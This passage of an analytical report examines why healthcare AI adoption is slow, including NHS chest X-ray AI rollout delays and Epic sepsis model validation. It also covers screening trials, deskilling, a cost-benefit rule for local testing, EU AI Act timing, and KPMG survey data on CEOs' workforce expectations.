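Much of the delay came before installation. Regional networks of trusts each chose the software from between four and nine bids, and some members of the selection panels doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Losing suppliers asked for explanations, alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so in some networks every trust had to complete its own. In the three networks the researchers studied most closely, contracts due by November 2023 came in March, May and September 2024.

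The software then had to receive scans from each hospital's picture archive and return its results to the system in which radiologists write their reports. Trusts had bought these systems from different suppliers, so technicians often had to rebuild the connection in each trust. One network avoided this because it had already standardised its systems. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a common archive, which delayed this tool but should make the next AI tool easier to install.

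Jonathan Di Michiel of KPMG Australia also writes in KPMG's Global tech report that many small trials "produce amazing results", but that organisations struggle to extend them across old systems that don't connect.

Every new connection also gives attackers another possible way in. The healthcare technology leaders in that survey named cybersecurity as the biggest barrier to AI, followed by unreliable data, which includes false output from the AI itself. Regulation was another prominent concern. Forty-one per cent expected to raise cybersecurity spending by more than 10% in the coming year, and 34% expected to raise AI spending by that much, so the two may compete for the same budget.

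Once the software was connected, hospitals tested it on old scans. Some then ran it in "shadow mode", processing new scans without affecting patients' care. They also needed approval from their own data-protection and patient-safety committees. Each trust had its own forms, and many couldn't or wouldn't accept paperwork in another format. Some committees met rarely. One trust got approval sooner by inviting its clinical safety officer to an extended project meeting to go through the possible hazards together.

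KPMG calls weak governance and limited expertise the most significant challenge for healthcare organisations, and 42% of respondents cited it. The figure seems to come from a question about barriers to collaborating on emerging technology, and to include everyone who ranked this barrier among their top five. It is therefore weak evidence about how often weak governance delays AI in particular.

Suppliers usually trained "super users", who then taught their colleagues to use the software. One hospital couldn't restrict the AI to trained staff because its diagnostic system didn't control access for individual users. It decided to keep a log of who had been trained, but staff recognised that this would be much harder in an emergency department, where more people use the system and the users change more often.

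Training is a weak point elsewhere too. Pennic reported that in KLAS's research at 12 organisations using health records from the US software company Epic, fewer than a quarter of clinicians with AI tools agreed that they had had adequate training in managing AI-generated content. Some of the others may have had training and found it inadequate, so the article's summary overstates the finding when it describes the other 75% as being without guidance. In a survey of 204 healthcare professionals in the Netherlands by the medical technology company Philips, more than half said their use of AI tools provided by their employer had grown over the past year. *FHI 2026*, ICT&health's article on the survey, reports that training, governance and integration had not kept up.

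AI costs continue after installation. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the chief AI officer of Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, found maintenance costs for clinical AI "far higher" than expected. The Google Cloud report that Hughes covered lists unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity as the main obstacles to moving beyond pilots. Budgeting is harder when a supplier charges for each use, because the bill grows as more staff use the tool.

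Dutch hospitals need to invest more and more in new technology and information security while their long-term funding lags behind, according to a KPMG report covered by Wilman (2026) in *Oplopende IT-kosten bedreigen digitalisering ziekenhuizen* ("Rising IT costs threaten hospitals' digitalisation").

In the English programme, the recorded costs of implementation were modest for a radiology department, but the records had gaps and some of the burden was staff time. According to Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the programme's evaluators, hospitals often gave project management to local IT specialists or clinicians on top of their usual work. Their inexperience sometimes delayed the start.

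Trusts found monitoring the software harder still. To measure its effect, evaluators needed data on how trusts had performed before it arrived, and seven of the ten networks in the study had trouble supplying that data quickly. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, told the Nuffield Trust that the biggest surprise was how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the software's impact. Decisions about which sites to fund had apparently not taken this ability into account.

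Deloitte's survey of 64 US healthcare finance chiefs gives no sign that organisations get better at measuring AI's value as they expand its use. Among those whose organisations were scaling AI, 18% reported mature ways of attributing financial results to it, compared with 31% of those at an earlier stage. These percentages probably represent about 5 of 28 people and 11 of 36, so the difference could easily be chance.

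Someone also has to be accountable for the result. Senior clinicians in some English networks asked who would be responsible if a patient's condition were missed, and their training didn't cover this. The programme's rules required a human to read each scan before seeing the AI's assessment, and the human's reading took precedence. That makes whoever reads the scan responsible for the report. It is less clear who is responsible if a scan waits too long because the software put it low in the queue.

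A rollout can even go backwards. One site's supplier went bankrupt, and the trust had to stop using the tool.

### The argument for moving faster

People who argue for faster adoption assume that AI tools that work in pilots would bring similar benefits elsewhere. If they are right, patients and staff are missing out on those benefits because few organisations have spread the tools widely, and leaders should move faster.

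In the survey of US health-system technology leaders that found 4% had scaled AI, 94% said delays in putting AI into operation would leave their organisation at a competitive disadvantage, according to a page on Missouri's rural health information site. This is a reason for a hospital to keep up with its rivals, but it doesn't show that patients would be better off if all hospitals adopted AI faster.

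KPMG attaches more conditions to the argument. In the Global tech report, Beccy Fenton warns that steady, incremental improvements risk leaving healthcare behind other industries, and calls for "controlled acceleration". By this she means aligning data, governance and operating models (the way an organisation divides up work and decisions) so that spending on technology leads to clinical and financial benefits. She wants organisations to build trust, scale technology safely and govern it well. The report also recommends testing tools rigorously before they go live and having people critically assess the tools' output.

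This is mostly advice to remove the obstacles the English trusts met, and much of it would also suit a cautious hospital. KPMG doesn't explain what an organisation should do when acceleration and control conflict, for example when a supplier is ready but the local test needs another three months. In the same report, 44% of healthcare respondents prefer to wait for proven technology, 33% adopt it selectively and 23% are willing to embrace disruptive technology at scale. KPMG suggests that such caution could slow some organisations, but its survey doesn't compare how patients fared under each approach.

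KPMG found that only 2% of healthcare organisations have scaled AI, by its definition. But a hospital can use every tool that clearly helps and still not meet that definition, so the figure is poor evidence that good tools are going unused.

More tools may not bring more benefits either. In the KLAS research, clinicians' satisfaction rose as they adopted up to four AI tools, then levelled off, and five or more added clutter. Dyrda (2026), in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold*, reports that senior doctors and nurses at major US health systems think investment in AI is outpacing strategic discipline. Owens (2026), in *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care*, warns that without intervention AI is on course to make US healthcare even more expensive and wasteful. If they are right, some organisations need to choose their tools better before they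 spread AI faster.

### Whether a pilot's results carry over

Epic's sepsis model is the best-known case of a tool that performed worse at other sites than its maker had reported. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports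 that results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order may look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that no longer had this flaw and that each hospital could tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had each tuned it first. It did better than the original at all four, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

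| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC, version 2 | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Even a fairly accurate model produces many false alarms when the condition is rare. About 41 of every 1,000 visits in Michigan involved sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 959, or about 163. So only 25 of the 188 flagged visits, or 13%, involved sepsis.

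The thresholds show why local testing matters. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its alert at 14 on the model's 0-to-100 scale, while Emory could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases without any obvious sign that something was wrong.

AI has worked much better in routine breast screening. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Nora Eisemann and colleagues studied 463,094 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and using AI did not lead them to call back more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed.

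MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, doesn't have that weakness. In the final results, which Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026, 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI had a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 screened in the usual way. The difference could be due to chance, but the results met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse.

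Breast screening may suit AI because the images and patients are fairly similar from one site to the next. Sepsis prediction depends more on local habits. The new Epic model, for instance, can't predict sepsis reliably in the first hour of care without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour without a blood count available, so the researchers had to exclude them.

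A tool can also work as intended at a new site and still fail to help patients. In England, the LungIMPACT trial tested whether AI that moved abnormal chest X-rays up the queue would speed up lung cancer diagnosis. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five NHS trusts, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led it. The median time for a radiologist to report on an X-ray fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with AI prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that wasn't significant, and patients didn't start treatment any sooner.

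Nick Woznitza, who led the research, said the bottleneck was in the steps after the X-ray report, such as getting a CT appointment and a clinic slot, which the trial deliberately left unchanged. The researchers recommend that a suspicious X-ray automatically trigger a CT booking, clinical review and referral before the patient leaves the department. This is a concrete example of the care redesign that KPMG says organisations must undertake, but the trial did not test it.

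Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, conclude that AI should not be used to reorder the queue of X-rays requested by family doctors in the UK. Less than three months later, the government announced £20 million to extend chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). In its release, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, the government expects more patients to start treatment within 62 days of referral because X-rays will be analysed faster.

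LungIMPACT gives little support for that expectation unless hospitals also add CT capacity or use the AI differently. The Nuffield Trust evaluators found better outcomes in trusts without major CT capacity problems. They also judged the software cost-effective overall, but the health gain was negligible.

A pilot's benefits carry over for some tools but not others, and a hospital can't tell from a single successful pilot which kind it is buying.

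### Harms from wide use

Doctors who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out polyps during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

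That is a large drop, and the doctors were experienced. But the study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. The study also doesn't show that patients did worse overall, since those who had AI-assisted procedures may have benefited. The lost skill would matter most when the software fails or a hospital loses access to it, as the English trust with the bankrupt supplier did.

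Clinicians can also accept an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, while the others scored about 85%. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, so training alone may not be enough protection. Doctors have more chances to notice a mistake with real patients than with written cases, so the effect in a hospital could be smaller.

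False alarms are a more familiar harm, because nurses who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the true ones. Staff who responded to every alert from Epic's second sepsis model would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case that developed within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts for the same patient, as Wong and colleagues recommend, but this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

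### Caution and the cost of delay

The case for caution is strong when these problems combine. Pilots tend to run where staff are keen and suppliers provide extra help, so a tool looks better in a pilot than it will in ordinary use. A wide rollout can then repeat the same fault in hundreds of hospitals. Many of them can't measure the tool's effect, so the fault may persist for years while staff lose some of the skill they would need to notice it. Waiting is safer because a hospital can still adopt the tool later but can't undo the harm to patients from adopting it too soon.

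The first Epic sepsis model followed much of this course. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before outside researchers showed that it often performed poorly. By this argument, some of the slowness in healthcare is useful because it gives researchers time to find out which tools should spread.

One argument against waiting is that delay also harms patients. In LungIMPACT, the AI flagged abnormalities on 53 X-rays from patients who turned out to have cancer, but the radiologists' reports did not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both judged the X-ray abnormal. A hospital that had acted on the AI's warnings might have diagnosed some of them months earlier.

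It would have had to investigate many other warnings to do so. The AI and the radiologists disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, about 30% of the total. Experts who reviewed these disagreements found something that called for action in 6,750 of them, roughly one in four, and most of those findings were not cancer. Reviewing disagreements is a heavy workload for radiology departments that are already short of staff, but it could be worthwhile if researchers found a way to pick out the most worrying ones.

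Sepsis is another reason for urgency, because each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to studies cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. When Epic's new model caught a case, it typically warned 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system. Nobody has shown that these warnings save lives, because the four-system study did not measure the model's effect on deaths.

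The sepsis model is also the clearest example of AI spreading too slowly. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Those still using the first version already accept the risks of a sepsis model, and their staff already receive its alerts. At the same 60% detection rate, staff have to check about 7 to 14 flagged patients to find one with sepsis using the first version, compared with about 4 to 8 using the second. A hospital has little reason to keep the first version longer than it takes to tune and test the second.

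### How to decide for a given tool

A hospital can calculate whether a local test is worth the delay. Suppose the test takes t months and reliably shows whether the tool helps or harms patients there. Let p be the probability that the tool helps, b the monthly benefit if it does, and h the monthly harm if it doesn't. Let T be the number of months a harmful tool would stay in use before anyone noticed.

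Testing first costs the hospital p × b × t in benefits, on average, and avoids (1 − p) × h × T in harm. The test is therefore worthwhile if

(1 − p) × h × T > p × b × t.

Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of helping, and a bad tool does as much harm per month as a good one does good. Testing it first is then worthwhile if the hospital would otherwise take more than four times the length of the test to notice that the tool was harmful. For a three-month test, that means more than a year. If good monitoring would reveal the problem within three months, the hospital should start at once and watch the results.

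Real tests are less reliable than this, and the numbers are hard to estimate, but the calculation shows which factors matter. Evidence from several outside sites raises p, so a screening programme that closely resembles the German or Swedish one has less reason to wait than a hospital buying a new risk model that only its maker has tested. The harm, h, is small for a tool that drafts supplier invoices for staff to check, but could be large for one that decides which scans can wait.

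The benefit, b, depends on the rest of the pathway. A trust with a long queue for CT scans loses little by waiting to install software that only speeds up X-ray reports. Shadow mode can also reduce the delay caused by testing, since staff can connect the software and begin training during the test.

Monitoring matters most in practice because it reduces T for every tool a hospital uses. Many of the English trusts were badly placed to move quickly for this reason, even though the programme had funded them to do so. A hospital that built up its data and analysis first would look slow in a survey like KPMG's, but could safely adopt its next ten tools faster.

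### Rules that affect the pace

Some of the main legal duties for medical AI in the European Union have not yet started. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Organisations that use these systems will have to monitor how they work and assign competent people to oversee them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

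The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists individually, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency and pricing health insurance. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The 2024 Act included medical devices in this group. The medical device laws still apply in the meantime, so a company can't sell diagnostic software that doesn't meet them.

The postponement gives suppliers and hospitals more time to prepare. It could also weaken protection for patients, because the Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Fenton told KPMG's researchers that some technology companies had turned away from the UK and the EU because regulatory standards there are high. The delay may bring some of them back, but a hospital that installs their tools in 2027 will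 have to do more of the checking itself.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up governance for AI, train their staff, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor them after installation and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, as is the certification that the two organisations planned to base on it. Following the guidance closely slows a rollout, but a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation.

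## Why chief executives who invest in AI expect to employ more people

In KPMG's survey, 91 of the 100 healthcare chief executives expect their workforce to grow over the next three years. That is close to the 89% that EconoTimes reported for all 1,400 chief executives, though ICT&health called it one of the report's most striking findings. With only 100 healthcare respondents, the true figure for healthcare could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%, a range that includes 89%. Chief executives in other industries share the expectation, so a shortage of nurses can't be the main reason that chief executives in general hold it.

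The 91% also includes leaders who expect any increase in headcount, however small. KPMG asked about the size of the increase in the US part of the survey, which covers 400 chief executives from many industries. Lichtenberg reports that 60% of them expected growth of less than 5% over the three years, 26% expected 6% to 10%, and 2% expected 11% to 25%. Growth of 5% over three years is about 1.6% a year. If healthcare leaders are similar, most of the 91% expect a small increase.

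### Headcount, staff per patient and the mix of roles

KPMG asked about total headcount, which can rise even while AI changes how many staff an organisation needs for each patient or what those staff do.

Suppose a hospital group employs 10,000 people, demand for its care grows by 3% a year, and AI raises output per worker (the amount of care each employee provides) by 1% a year. After three years it needs

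10,000 × (1.03 ÷ 1.01)³ ≈ 10,606 people.

A healthcare organisation with 10,000 staff whose patient numbers grow by 3% a year would need about 10,927 staff after three years if output per worker stayed the same. If AI reduced the number of staff needed per patient by 2.9%, the organisation would need about 321 fewer people. Its workforce would still grow by 6.1%, instead of 9.3%, so its chief executive would truthfully tell KPMG to expect growth.

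The mix of roles could change much more than the total. If 2,000 of the original staff did clerical work and the group cut those jobs by 10%, it would have 1,800 clerical staff and 8,806 others, 10% more than before. A newspaper could accurately report that the group was cutting jobs because of AI, or that it was hiring.

Headcount falls only if output per worker grows faster than demand. If output per worker grew by 4% a year instead of 1%, the group would need 9,714 people. The gains measured so far from AI scribes are far smaller. The study of five US health systems found a 1.7% increase in visits. A one-off gain of that size would reduce the extra clinicians needed after three years from 9.3% to about 7.4%.

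A much bolder forecast is that by 2030 the front-runners will do three times the work with the same staff. It comes from *Innovaccer-CHIME 2030 Survey Reveals AI Will Automate Nearly Two-Thirds of Administrative Work* (Pennic, 2026), which describes a survey of 73 US health system leaders by Innovaccer, which sells AI software to health systems, and CHIME, a professional body for their technology chiefs. Output per worker would have to grow by about 32% a year for four years. If demand grew by only 3% a year, these organisations would then need less than two-fifths of their present staff. This is very hard to reconcile with KPMG's 91%, unless the forecast applies only to a few organisations or mainly to their paperwork.

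### Demand and shortages

Official US projections support the expectation of growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the US economy will add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035 (*Employment Projections*, 2026). Healthcare and social assistance accounts for 2.2 million of them (Ma, 2026), more than a third.

The previous edition projected that the sector would grow by 8.4% from 2024 to 2034, faster than any other, because of an ageing population and more chronic illness, such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes (Becker's Hospital Review, *12 fastest-growing healthcare jobs by 2034*). At a steady pace, that is about 2.4% over three years. A chief executive who expected only average growth would therefore be among KPMG's 91%.

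Much of the growth is in work that today's hospital AI hardly affects. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the bureau projects 847,300 new jobs for home health and personal care aides, who help people with tasks such as washing and dressing. Many aides work for agencies too small to appear in KPMG's survey, so these projections are better evidence about the sector than about the hundred respondents. Hospitals are more likely to employ registered nurses and health services managers, who are also high on the list.

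Healthcare organisations that want more staff may not find them. KPMG's 2025 Healthcare CEO Outlook cites a World Health Organization (WHO) projection that the world will be short of 11 million health workers by 2030. Deloitte's *2026 global health care outlook* cites a WHO projection of a shortage of 4.5 million nurses by the same year, and reports that 40% of general practitioners in the UK expect to leave the profession within five years.

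If these projections are roughly right, some of the 91% will probably be disappointed. A large hospital group can still grow by recruiting from smaller ones or buying them, but neither increases the total number of health workers. KPMG surveyed large organisations, so nearly all of its respondents could be right even if employment across the sector barely rose.

US healthcare employment was still growing in November 2025, when the national unemployment rate reached a four-year high of 4.6%. But Becker's Hospital Review reported that at least 93 hospitals cut jobs that year.

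The wider labour market has been weak since then. Payrolls grew by about half a per cent in the year to October 2026, judging by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). These totals combine all industries, so healthcare employment could have grown while employment in other industries shrank.

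### Clerical, coding and transcription jobs

AI is most likely to replace people in jobs that mostly involve handling text. The US had about 200,700 medical records specialists in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They check patients' information so that the codes on records and bills are correct, and AI billing software now proposes many of those codes. According to the Bureau, medical transcriptionists turn doctors' recordings into formal reports and edit them. Ambient AI scribes do similar work.

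There is little direct evidence of AI's effect on these jobs. The clearest case is UW Health, where most clinicians who had used remote human scribes stopped after AI scribes were introduced. If an outside company employed those scribes, the hospital's headcount would not have changed. A survey of hospital chief executives can easily miss job losses at suppliers.

Chief executives could correctly report a growing workforce even if these occupations suffered severe job losses. If all 200,700 medical records jobs disappeared by 2035, the loss would equal about 9% of the 2.2 million jobs that the bureau expects the sector to add.

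Medical coding jobs may also change rather than disappear. Drew Corrigan, who leads KPMG's US healthcare practice, expects AI to make back-office work significantly more efficient but suspects that industry expertise will still be highly valued. For example, if insurers challenge more of a hospital's AI-assisted bills, the hospital may need experienced coders to defend them.

### What executives say they are changing

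KPMG also asks chief executives how AI is changing their workforce plans for the next two to five years. The healthcare answers below come from the 110 leaders in the 2025 survey, who work in many countries. The other columns cover US chief executives in all industries. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Change in workforce strategy | Healthcare, worldwide, 2025 | All industries, US, 2025 | All industries, US, 2026 |
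|---|---|---|---|
| Retaining and retraining high-potential staff | 71% | 75% | 83% |
| Redesigning roles and career paths | 70% | 65% | 86% |
| Hiring people with AI and technology skills | 56% | 64% | 79% |
| Planning reductions in some areas | 51% | 35% | 53% |

In 2025, healthcare leaders were more likely than US leaders in general to be planning cuts, despite the shortage of health workers. The 16-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce, though differences between the countries surveyed may explain some of it. KPMG thinks the cuts are likely to affect administrative and back-office roles rather than direct patient care. That is consistent with what the technology can do, but KPMG is guessing, because the survey's answer option mentions only "some areas".

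Chief executives can plan cuts in some areas and still expect their workforce to grow. In the 2026 US survey, 53% planned such cuts and 89% expected a larger workforce. These shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents must have given both answers. KPMG's US chief, Tim Walsh, told Lichtenberg that most businesses are looking for parts of their operations where they can use fewer people or expand what they do.

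Many of the 86% who said in October that they were redesigning roles may have only just begun. In a smaller KPMG survey of 100 US chief executives earlier in 2026, 67% had an initial view but had not yet redefined roles or career paths for AI (KPMG, 2026). Redesign could take longer in healthcare, because licensing laws restrict which tasks one profession can take over from another and many clinicians lack adequate training in AI.

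New employees may notice the changes first. *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that three-quarters of the US chief executives are reconsidering what they require for entry-level jobs. WittKieffer found that 59% of health-system technology chiefs expect the mix of skills to shift, though they were probably referring to their own technology teams rather than ward staff.

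### Whether AI complements scarce staff or has yet to replace them

One explanation for the 91% is that AI complements health workers. A hospital with vacancies and a waiting list has more work than its staff can do. If AI saves them time, the hospital can treat more patients and may still want to fill its vacancies. KPMG wrote in its report on the 2025 survey that many healthcare leaders hoped AI would help close the workforce gap, and Deloitte found that workforce problems were health system executives' top concern for 2026.

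This explanation depends on someone paying for the extra care, and on organisations using the time they save for treatment, which they have rarely done so far. Other answers in KPMG's 2025 survey also fit it poorly. When KPMG asked healthcare leaders which labour-market factor affected them most, 19% chose retirements combined with a lack of skilled replacements, fewer than chose generational gaps in skills (29%) or employees relying on automation instead of learning (23%). Only 4% named attracting and retaining staff as a priority, although KPMG seems to have allowed just one choice.

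The other explanation is that leaders expect growth because AI has changed little in their organisations so far. Ninety-eight of the hundred had not fully scaled it, and they may be planning the next three years much as they would have without it. The share of US chief executives planning cuts rose from 35% to 53% in a year, which would fit with leaders revising their plans as they learn what the tools can do.

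A survey by the consulting firm EY suggests that chief executives' expectations depend on how far ahead they look. EY polled 1,200 chief executives in 21 countries in August and September 2026, almost exactly when KPMG ran its survey. Four in five expected AI to affect roles, skills and the organisation of work more than the size of the workforce over the next three years. But Human Resources Director's *AI will drive growth at lower headcount, CEOs believe* (2026) reports that 46% of the Canadian respondents at large companies believed many companies would reach their long-term growth targets with fewer people than today. Predicting job losses at "many companies" is easier than predicting them at one's own, so this answer doesn't contradict KPMG's. Still, some leaders who expect little change by 2029 may expect a smaller workforce later.

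KPMG's African results are weak evidence against the idea that slow progress with AI explains the expected growth. If it did, leaders who felt behind should be the most likely to expect a larger workforce. African chief executives were far less likely than others to say their organisation was keeping pace with AI, but 84% expected headcount to rise, slightly below the global 89%. The evidence is weak because African economies differ from others in many other ways.

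The survey can't show which explanation is right, because nearly all leaders would expect growth in 2026 under either one. Answers from leaders who had already scaled AI would help distinguish them, but only two respondents had. KPMG could compare the 52 who reported AI in multiple areas with the 41 who were experimenting or using it selectively. But only nine of the hundred did not expect growth, so the difference would be convincing only if nearly all nine were in the same group. It would be more useful to ask each leader how many staff they expect to need, and how many they would need without AI.

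### Whether executives' hiring forecasts come true

According to KPMG, 92% of chief executives across all industries planned in 2025 to increase headcount over the next three years. It won't be fully clear until 2028 whether they did.

Shorter-term forecasts for 2026 differed. In a Yale School of Management survey in December 2025, a third of chief executives planned to enlarge their teams in 2026 and the rest planned to maintain or reduce them, Becker's Hospital Review reported. About three months later, Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reported that 55% of the US chief executives in KPMG's smaller survey expected AI to increase their hiring that year, 36% expected no change and 9% planned cuts because of AI. Some of the gap may exist because the Yale question was about team size and KPMG's was about hiring, and a company can hire more people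 but still shrink if enough employees leave.

The slow growth of US payrolls in 2026 looks closer to the Yale answers, but it is a poor test because national payrolls include small firms and public employers that neither survey was designed to represent. There seems to be no published study of whether the organisations in KPMG's surveys later hired as their leaders predicted. KPMG could do one, because it knows who answered and many large organisations publish annual headcounts.
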